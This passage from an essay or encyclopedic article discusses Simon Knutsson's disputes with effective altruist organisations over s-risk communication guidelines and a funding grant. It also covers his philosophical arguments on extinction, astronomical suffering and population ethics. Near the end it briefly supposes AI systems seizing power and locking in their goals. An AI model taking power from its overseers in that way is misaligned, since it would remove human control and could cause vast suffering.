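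Both texts reject violence in almost the same words and recommend reading about moral uncertainty and cooperation. But Beckstead mostly asks longtermists to add something to what they write, and never asks anyone to write less about how good the future could be. EAF also asks its side to leave something out.

The Effective Altruism Foundation made both texts public in December 2019, in its review of the year. A commenter objected that the arrangement was uneven. Longtermists who give happiness and suffering equal weight already think astronomical suffering would be terrible, so they can easily mention it, whereas suffering-focused writers have to undermine their own ethical views. EAF replied that both texts recommend mentioning moral uncertainty and the arguments that matter to the other side. It also argued that balanced writing would win more effective altruists over to suffering-focused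 ethics. The commenter conceded that the arrangement might be fair, but still saw a difference in what each side had to do.

The commenter's objection seems mostly right, although it underrates Beckstead's request that longtermists point out assumptions such as the high value of creating many flourishing generations, on which much of their case depends. Still, pointing out an assumption is a much smaller concession than ceasing to promote it. The commenter also noticed that the arrangement could greatly benefit people whose main aim is to get others working on s-risks, but be a loss for people who think it important to promote suffering-focused ethics itself.

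### The grant

Stefan Torges, one of EAF's two executive directors, showed Knutsson both texts on 18 July 2019. Knutsson criticised them, and on 29 July he proposed that FRI remove him from its website, which it did. That month Open Philanthropy awarded EAF the grant, to be spent over two years. Beckstead was one of the two people who had investigated the grant.

Knutsson says he gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that the grant might not have gone ahead without the guidelines. He says he also heard, in effect, that he could probably get funding himself if he followed them. He understood the guidelines to bind people EAF employed or funded, though the surviving text is phrased as encouragement. He no longer has the July version, which EAF declined to share, and he suspects the September version is softer because of his criticism. He also asks whether the grant served partly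 to silence pessimistic views.

After publishing the essay, Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, and whether it had ever encouraged a grantee not to write favourably about the idea that the future will be bad. By his account, Open Philanthropy replied twice that it had nothing to add to its page about the grant (Knutsson, 2019). He asked EAF similar questions, including whether Beckstead had wanted writers to cite his dissertation, which EAF suggests citing. According to a second account by Knutsson (2019), Torges first replied that he couldn't share further information, and then that EAF was not interested in discussing the issue with Knutsson. Both organisations had publicly described themselves as committed to openness or transparency.

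Other public statements answer some of these questions. On its page about the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had felt ambivalent about EAF's work because speculative, suffering-focused ideas could be counterproductive unless communicated carefully. It said a major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put more emphasis on goals that different value systems share. EAF wrote in its review that it had worked with Beckstead on the guidelines and expected its own set to make major funders more interested in s-risks, citing this grant as an example. In EAF's text, Vollmer and colleagues list "increased access to large donors" among the benefits of cooperation and credit Beckstead with a set of examples about violence.

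It is therefore fairly clear, even without Knutsson's private conversation, that the guidelines helped EAF get the money. But these statements don't show that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition, that Beckstead chose the reading list, or that anyone aimed to suppress a rival ethical view. EAF had begun drafting the guidelines in March, and it says it had already moved away from public moral advocacy because of feedback from other effective altruists and because it considered research more pressing. Open Philanthropy may have been rewarding a change that EAF wanted to make anyway.

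Knutsson doubts that fear of violence was the only reason for asking pessimists to hold back. He argues that Beckstead, Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord have all promoted views close to traditional utilitarianism, and that those views can also require killing. Someone who is sure that the future will be astronomically good, trusts only their own calculations and acts on them literally might do terrible things to protect that future. This is a good objection to asking only pessimists to hold back, but much weaker evidence of other motives, because EAF's authors also wanted to reduce suffering and had their own reasons to fear a violent follower. They thought that an attempt to cause extinction would probably fail or backfire and increase suffering, and that it could make their community despised. They admitted that they knew of no specific instances of such aggression.

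The guidelines allowed people to publish their views and instructed them to put honesty first, so "silence" is too strong a word. But even on the most innocent account, a funder gave money to one side of a philosophical dispute after that side had agreed to argue its case less, and the officer who worked on the agreement had defended the opposite position. People who noticed that few researchers were defending pessimism could easily have concluded that few believed it. Most of them could not have known about the agreement until Knutsson published his essay in October 2019.

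### Replies and what became of the guidelines

In its review, EAF defended the guidelines as a matter of responsibility. It wanted anyone its writings persuaded to prioritize s-risks to share its commitment to cooperation and non-violence. It also hoped that popular effective altruist material would cover s-risks more. But it acknowledged that it hadn't sought feedback systematically enough and should have published the full texts sooner. Publishing them addressed the complaint about secrecy, but not the complaint that the guidelines discouraged people from defending a view.

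Knutsson's essay got a poor reception on the Effective Altruism Forum, where several readers thought it petty or badly researched. One critic thought guidelines against encouraging people to end the world were very reasonable, and faulted Knutsson for making almost no attempt to check his claims or to let the people he accused respond first. Another said a better-researched piece a third as long could have been valuable.

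Knutsson answers that he didn't expect an honest conversation with many of these people, that he would have had to check whatever they told him, and that with a higher standard he might never have published. In 2018 he had shown an earlier and substantially different draft to some of them, including the people who wrote EAF's guidelines. His critics still have a point, since he had to correct one of his lesser accusations after the person concerned replied. Asking about the grant first would probably have changed little, because both organisations refused to answer when he did ask.

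A better criticism of Knutsson is that he quotes EAF's text at length but leaves out the instruction to side with honesty, and tells readers almost nothing about what Beckstead asked of longtermists. The commenter who later called the trade lopsided had known only about EAF's side of it and was at first pleased to learn of Beckstead's text. EAF replied that the earlier criticism had left readers with an incomplete or incorrect impression, which seems fair.

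It is unclear whether the guidelines still apply. In 2020, EAF and FRI brought their work on s-risks together under a new name, the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center had planned to reassess the guidelines at the end of that year but postponed this by a few months, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. In its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, it announced that it had extended its commitment "until at least the end of 2022" after talking to Open Philanthropy's staff. This consultation suggests that the guidelines were part of a continuing understanding between the Center and its funder, not merely advice to writers.

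The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) does not mention the guidelines, but the organisation still described itself as careful in how it communicates about s-risks. It left much of its research unpublished because it considered raising the salience of s-risks potentially harmful. In one respect this goes further than the 2019 text, which encouraged people to write about practical ways to reduce s-risks. The organisation remains active and reported a change of leadership in 2025 (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025).

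### Reading lists and Oxford-style effective altruism

Knutsson sees the guidelines as part of an older pattern. He argues that philosophers at CEA and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) show students and the public only the literature that fits their own ethics. One example is a syllabus that CEA compiled for university lecturers, which has a module on the far future and existential risk. CEA trustees Beckstead, Ord and Hilary Greaves wrote three of the module's seven readings. Bostrom, who directed FHI, wrote two, and Jason Matheny, who had once been affiliated with FHI, wrote one. The seventh is a newspaper article by the astronomer Martin Rees. Greaves's text is a survey and doesn't defend a position, but the module includes nothing by pessimists about creating new lives, such as David Benatar, Christoph Fehige or Clark Wolf.

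A forum critic said it was standard to compile syllabi from one's own and one's allies' writings. An academic replied that the standard practice is to represent fairly the views one rejects. The critic would be right about a movement's internal reading group, but CEA meant this syllabus mainly for courses in philosophy or political theory, where students should learn about the main opposing positions. The module is also hard to reconcile with Beckstead's guidelines, which CEA endorsed in July 2019. Under these, longtermists should point out that others may not value creating future generations. Knutsson found the syllabus still online that November. He has other similar examples, but he collected them as he came across them, so they can't show how common the practice is.

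In a draft essay written three years later, *On the results of Oxford-style effective altruism, existential risk, and longtermism*, Knutsson (2022) describes a style that he associates with CEA, FHI and related organisations, and to some extent with Open Philanthropy. He says this style combines traditional utilitarianism, or something close to it, with a focus on filling the far future with value, a drive to gain influence among students and the rich, and a belief that the ends justify the means. He exempts ordinary people who work for a charity and think of themselves as effective altruists.

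The last of these features fits poorly with the guidelines, since Beckstead recommends an essay against letting ends justify means. But his firm rule covers only severe violence. He says it does not cover, for example, a charity director who lies to donors to help the organisation succeed, though he adds that many such acts are wrong and that effective altruists should heavily discourage them. Nearly all of Knutsson's complaints are about honesty and openness, where the guidelines are much less strict.

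Knutsson suggests that the Oxford style may have drawn people and money away from preventing present suffering and violence and towards existential risk. Its reputation may also have put others off trying to do good effectively. A defender would point to the money these organisations have raised to fight poverty and the people they have made more altruistic. Knutsson answers that much of this would have happened anyway. In 1993 the World Bank published a study of which health measures give the best value for money, and GiveWell started in 2007, two years before Ord and others in Oxford began organising.

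These precedents show that the idea of effective giving did not depend on Oxford philosophers, but not how much people would have given without those philosophers. Knutsson says only that some people may have changed causes or stayed away, and doesn't estimate how many. Some projects have made such estimates. EAF, which is not one of the organisations he names, calculated that about $5.2 million it raised from professional poker players in 2018 would not otherwise have gone to the charities that received it. About a third went to longtermist charities. EAF was estimating its own success, but showing that Oxford-style effective altruism reduced ordinary altruism overall would require similar figures for the organisations Knutsson criticises.

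## Extinction, astronomical suffering and the value of creating happy beings

Knutsson believes that human extinction would probably be less bad than what will realistically happen if humanity survives. He said this most plainly in *Philosophical Pessimism* (2022), a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, where he also said it of all other species. The belief fits his view that nothing has positive value, which few people share. In his 2025 article in the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, he tries to reach practical conclusions about extinction and the far future without relying on that view.

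### Four purported disasters

In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) compares astronomical suffering, extinction, the possibility that positive value will never be created, and personal disasters, which are disasters for one individual, such as a serious illness or a bereavement. He writes "purported" because he doubts that all four are disasters.

Knutsson considers these problems together because a measure against one can make another more likely, and because money and attention given to one are unavailable for the others. For example, settling other planets might protect humanity from extinction, but it would also allow suffering there, and the money could have helped people who are ill now.

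Knutsson never writes out a ranking, but his assessments imply one.

| Purported disaster | Knutsson's assessment | What he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | A vast number of personal disasters, perhaps more intense than any today | Reduce the risk, for instance by preventing the most dangerous conflicts |
| Personal disasters | Very important, and the reference point for judging other priorities | Devote significant resources to them, especially where helping creates little risk |
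| Extinction | Bad because of the deaths and suffering involved, not as a separate concern | Treat it like other mass deaths, and avoid preventing it in ways that raise the risk of severe suffering |
| Positive value never created | Neither a disaster nor a risk | Nothing, though people who disagree should keep the risk of severe suffering low |

Knutsson ranks extinction third by considering its parts separately. He counts the deaths and suffering as personal disasters, and ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because there are more of them. The lost happiness of people who would have lived ranks last. The remaining part is the loss of things that already exist, such as a species, a culture or human knowledge. He doubts that these have value in themselves, and he thinks anyone who disagrees must still weigh them against the extreme suffering of individuals.

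For the last row, he asks the reader to imagine a lifeless planet. He says that nothing about it is bad and that it would be no disaster if it stayed lifeless. A longtermist can agree, because the case for filling the planet with happy beings requires only that this would be much better than leaving it empty, and something can be a great loss without being a disaster for anyone.

Of the ways to address personal disasters, Knutsson considers helping individuals who will exist anyway the least risky. Curing an older person's chronic joint pain, for example, has few side effects. Saving a life also enables any harm the survivor later causes, such as by buying animal products, and any suffering the survivor's descendants experience. He doesn't conclude that people should stop saving lives, and he notes that a person's absence can create risks too. But his method makes curing joint pain look morally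 simpler than pulling a child out of a river, and many readers will see that as a reason to distrust it.

### Risk, consent and pure benefits

Knutsson draws on the ethics of risk, particularly the work of the Swedish philosophers Sven Ove Hansson and Christian Munthe, rather than applying a general moral theory. On their approach, creating a risk counts morally against an act even if nothing goes wrong. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people on the road. Hansson adds that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, though other considerations can override it. Knutsson needs only a weaker idea that doesn't rely on rights, namely that greater potential gains for others aren't enough to justify risking a person's extreme suffering without their consent.

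Imposing a risk is worse when the possible harm is great, when the people at risk haven't agreed to it, when the benefit would go to someone else, or when the person deciding would benefit. Knutsson's example of the last is risking your life to make himself a fortune. He thinks it is also especially bad to risk great harm for a pure benefit, which he defines as one "that does not reduce anything bad".

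If a driver is rushing an injured person to hospital to prevent a lifetime of chronic pain, it seems right to drive a little less carefully than usual, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians. But it would be unjustifiable to endanger them to make somebody's pleasure more intense.

The example is persuasive, but pure benefits are hard to find in ordinary life. Knutsson points out that entertainment and convenience may not qualify, because they relieve boredom and frustration. On his theory of experience, every pleasure is a reduction in some disturbance, so no existing person could receive a pure benefit in the form of pleasure. The clearest remaining candidate is the happiness of someone who would otherwise never have existed. The principle therefore applies mainly to the one case he and longtermists disagree about, and intuitions about careless driving may be a poor guide to that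 case.

### The trade-off in settling space

Knutsson's main example is a long-term project to settle space so that vast numbers of happy beings can exist. His argument against it goes roughly as follows:

1. Settlement would allow far more beings to exist, and new technology could make suffering more intense, for instance through more effective torture.
2. Some of the futures that settlement makes possible therefore contain extreme suffering on an enormous scale.
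3. The beings who would suffer in those futures cannot consent to the risk.
4. They would probably not be the same individuals who would have been happy if things had gone well, because such different histories would produce different people.
5. The happiness would be a pure benefit, since creating new happy beings does not in itself relieve anyone's suffering.
6. It is especially hard to justify risking extreme harm to some, without their consent, for the pure benefit of others.
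7. People who want to create happy beings should therefore look for measures that keep this risk low.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that settlement has a 99% chance of producing a trillion happy lives and a 1% chance of producing a trillion lives of equally intense misery. The expected happiness is 990 billion lives' worth and the expected misery is 10 billion, so a traditional utilitarian favours settlement for its expected net gain of 980 billion. Knutsson sees a 1% chance of creating a trillion victims, none of whom had any prospect of being among the happy.

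Longtermists can accept the first three steps. Many would reject step 5, because a spacefaring civilisation might also cure diseases or rescue beings suffering elsewhere. Knutsson could reply that the project would then need a different justification, one that compares the suffering it would relieve with the suffering it would risk.

The deeper disagreement is about steps 4 and 6. A traditional utilitarian doesn't care whether the same individuals bear the risk and get the benefit. Other longtermists may think this matters among existing people but find it implausible to apply the same concern to whole generations. Some of the children born this year will have terrible lives, and the happiness of the others will not compensate them. If that made it wrong to create people, humanity should already have stopped having children. This implication wouldn't trouble Knutsson, since he thinks there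 is a strong case that having children is usually wrong. A reader who thinks another generation is permissible has good reason to doubt step 6, although existing people also rely on the next generation for care and company, so the benefit of having one isn't pure.

Knutsson concludes that measures to prevent extinction or create positive value should be limited to those that also reduce, or at least do not increase, personal disasters and s-risks. The abstract softens this with "generally", but the conclusion is still stricter than his premises support. He started from a requirement that good enough reasons can meet, and preventing billions of deaths is not a pure benefit.

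A vaccine programme against a pandemic that could kill everyone would prevent a huge number of personal disasters, but it would also make it slightly more likely that humanity survives, settles space and creates astronomical suffering. Knutsson doesn't say how much added risk is too much. Read strictly, his limit rules out the programme unless it lowers s-risks in some other way, which is hard to reconcile with his advice to treat deaths from extinction like any other mass deaths. If he means only that people should prefer measures with little risk, most longtermists could agree with him.

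### Are vast happy populations so important?

If creating happy beings were important enough, it might justify even large risks. In an essay on population ethics, Knutsson (2024) says he thinks newcomers are often told that the subject is extremely difficult and every theory has counterintuitive implications, yet that, all things considered, it is paramount to ensure that enormous happy populations exist. He disputes this account and thinks authors such as Hermann Vetter, Clark Wolf, David Benatar and Christoph Fehige had published most of the right answers by the 1990s.

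Wolf ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain, and uses other principles only to break ties. Fehige holds that no world can be better than an empty one. He compares a person with every preference satisfied to a barrel filled to the rim. A single frustrated preference leaves the barrel slightly less full, and no amount of satisfaction can fill it past the rim.

Knutsson's best argument against the opposing view is the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose a million people each have a welfare of 100, so P − N is 100 million. Now replace them with a million people in lifelong torment, each at −100, and 200 million people whose lives are barely worth living, each at 1. P − N is again 100 million, and with one more barely good life, traditional utilitarianism ranks the world with the tormented people higher. Knutsson complains that introductions by longtermists tend to concentrate on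 the milder Repugnant Conclusion, which involves no torment, and to leave the stronger objection out or put it in the notes.

People who claim that every theory has counterintuitive implications often cite six impossibility theorems by Gustaf Arrhenius, one of Knutsson's supervisors. Each theorem shows that no ranking of populations can meet a certain set of conditions. One condition requires that, for some number n, a population with n very happy people and one person whose life is slightly bad is at least as good as one with n + 1 people whose lives are barely good. Knutsson rejects this because he thinks other people's happiness cannot make up for the one bad life. Four of the theorems assume that such compensation is possible, and the other two compare levels of positive welfare, but he says there are no such levels.

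Knutsson is right that the theorems don't threaten his view, but this is because he gives up conditions that most people find compelling. He also treats other people's intuitions unevenly. The philosopher Johann Frick counts it against a theory if it implies that having children is wrong, because most people find that implausible. Knutsson calls that "close to no argument", yet he supports the objection from the Very Repugnant Conclusion by noting that he and "plenty of others" find the conclusion implausible. He says that these disagreements come down mostly to judgement and that he isn't trying to argue for his own position in the essay. The essay gives readers good reason to stop treating the value of vast happy populations as settled, but not much reason to think that such populations have no value.

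### How future beings will act

Optimists about the far future often imagine beings better than humans. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has pictured a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot. In a draft defending pessimism about the future, Knutsson (2022) argues that such visions leave out the badness of what these beings would do and be like.

He lists six kinds of acts and traits that he considers bad in themselves, usually because they make life worse for whoever has them:

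- harming others
- putting others at risk of harm
- enabling suffering for the sake of supposed goods
- ignoring harm for the sake of supposed goods
- holding optimistic views about value, such as the view that bliss can outweigh another's extreme misery
- not being pained by others' misery

Knutsson thinks an animal that kills to eat is worse off for being a killer, even if it doesn't know its prey can suffer. Competition makes harm common wherever life evolves. People who set out to fill space with happy beings would probably take risks with others' welfare, neglect current victims and feel optimistic about the result.

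A perfect society would also have this problem, because its members could never be sure that nobody was suffering in some distant part of the universe. They would either be pained by this uncertainty or have the bad trait of not being pained by it.

Krister Bykvist, Knutsson's other supervisor, objected that there are good acts and traits too, such as kindness. Knutsson's main reply is that there is an ideal way to be, and beings can only fall short of it. Like his account of pleasure, this treats the best possible state as merely neutral, so it will persuade few people who think kindness makes a life better. He also replies that no amount of kindness could make up for the most monstrous acts, which is easier to accept.

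Optimism is the weakest item on Knutsson's list. If bliss can outweigh misery, it isn't callous to believe that it can, so Knutsson must assume the optimists are wrong before counting their optimism against the future. He also doesn't estimate how bad any of these traits are. He claims only that they make the future worse than it would otherwise seem, and a longtermist who expects trillions of happy lives could accept this without changing any priorities.

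### Which priorities are permissible?

In another draft, *Permissible moderate paths to human extinction*, Knutsson (2022) asks which ordinary choices are permissible for someone who thinks extinction would be less bad than survival. He focuses on how people weigh priorities in politics, research and public debate, and does not discuss killing or sabotage. In his clearest example, which is about public spending, he thinks it is permissible to argue that governments should spend less on settling space and more on preventing gruesome violence today.

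He argues that publishing an opinion, advising a government and working in research are generally permissible, so they are also permissible for people with this view unless something about the view or their motives makes a difference. He finds no such difference, because the view concerns which outcome is less bad, and someone can hold it out of concern for victims without wishing for extinction. He accepts that elected officials and civil servants may have to respect what the public wants, and that a job's duties can rule out acting on private opinions about extinction.

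This is convincing about space budgets, since many people who want humanity to survive would also rather spend the money on preventing violence. His biotechnology example is harder. A technology might cure terrible diseases but carry some risk of ending humanity, and people will disagree about whether to accept that risk. Taking part in the decision seems permissible. But accepting the risk would expose everyone alive to death, mostly without their consent, and by the standards of his 2025 article that needs a very strong justification, even when the benefit is relieving suffering.

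In the draft, Knutsson also observes that people who are extremely worried about extinction might be less willing to help a country under attack, for fear of escalation. This raises a problem for one of the main proposals in his 2025 article, which is to help victims of wars of aggression in ways that strengthen their defences. He says such help also seems good for avoiding extinction. It may be, if it discourages future wars, but if the aggressor has nuclear weapons, it could also lead to the escalation mentioned in the draft.

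### The case for survival

Longtermists who give priority to preventing extinction usually argue from expected value. A measure that lowers the probability of extinction by d is worth d × (S − E), where S is the expected value of the future if humanity survives and E is the expected value if it doesn't. If S is astronomically large, the measure is worth a great deal even when d is tiny. As the Sentience Institute points out, the priority therefore depends on assuming that survival and the settlement of space have a highly positive expected value.

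The main reason for optimism is that many people try to create happiness and very few want suffering for its own sake. As humanity becomes more powerful, it should get more of what it wants. Derek Parfit expected that people would soon be able to prevent most human suffering. But people can cause enormous suffering without wanting it. Hardly anyone who buys meat wants animals to suffer, yet the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose to about 70 billion by 2020, mostly because of factory farming, according to Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023).

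How much optimism is enough depends on how heavily suffering counts. Suppose very happy futures are 50 times as likely as equally large terrible ones. S is then positive for anyone who gives suffering less than 50 times the weight of happiness, including traditional utilitarians, and negative for anyone who gives it more. In *Pessimism about the future*, Roger Crisp suggests that perhaps no amount of good can compensate for something as bad as agonising torture, and concludes that pessimism is no less reasonable than optimism. Ingemar Hedenius had held a similar view, which Lars Bergström discusses in *The consequences of pessimism*, a 1978 essay that Knutsson translated.

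This is a much stronger argument for Knutsson than his denial of positive value. People can believe that wonderful experiences have positive value and still doubt that they make up for torture. But a negative S does not settle whether extinction would be better, because the suffering of wild animals, or of beings that other civilisations create, could make E negative too.

Some longtermists argue that humanity should survive even if nobody knows whether S is positive, because survivors could study the question and choose not to expand if they decided that preventing suffering mattered most. DiGiovanni answers that in most futures with astronomical suffering, careful people have already lost control, perhaps because AI systems took power or settlers spread too far apart to coordinate. This seems right, and it greatly weakens the argument as a reason to prioritize preventing extinction. The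 argument still has some force for people who expect a long period of careful reflection before anyone settles space.

### Reducing s-risks and cooperating

In March 2025, participants in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* debated whether additional work should go to reducing the chance of extinction or to improving the futures in which humanity survives. A reader posted a link to Knutsson's article, which had come out a week earlier. Because the article limits extinction measures, the reader guessed that Knutsson would lean against prioritizing extinction risk. That is surely right, although Knutsson would describe the alternative as making the future less bad. The post consists mostly of quotations from the article, with no assessment of its argument. Another participant noted that people kept asking what anyone could do to improve the future.

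Knutsson's answer combines conflict prevention with moral improvement. He wants people to become more compassionate and cautious, and to be content with enough, to the point of seeing a planet without sentient beings as fine as it is. He also suggests that some philosophical ideas may raise s-risks, such as the view that adding happy lives is important even if it means more extreme suffering. He adds that if an idea does so, "it obviously does not follow that it should be silenced". The 2019 communication guidelines did not fully apply this principle to pessimism.

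DiGiovanni emphasizes AI more, because AI systems might gain great power and lock in their goals for a very long time. He recommends research on designs that make destructive conflict between such systems less likely, and broader work on political institutions and on norms against risking large-scale suffering. He concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. But few people work on them, so extra effort may achieve more, and he thinks severe suffering is worth preventing on most moral views, even though those views differ on what is good.

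That agreement is also a reason to cooperate. Many suffering-focused writers think people who share their view should concentrate on s-risks and work with those who want humanity to survive, or at least not obstruct them. Their reasons are that most people want to go on living, a suffering-focused view might be mistaken, and each side can achieve more with the other's help. In practice, Knutsson recommends much the same work, since he looks for measures both sides can support.

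The two approaches lead to different choices when a bargain is available. Suppose a group of longtermists offers to fund a large programme against s-risks if suffering-focused researchers support a pandemic programme that slightly raises those risks. A cooperative researcher would accept if the two programmes together reduced expected suffering. Knutsson's limit applies to each measure, so on a strict reading he would have to refuse to support the pandemic programme, even though refusing would result in more expected suffering.
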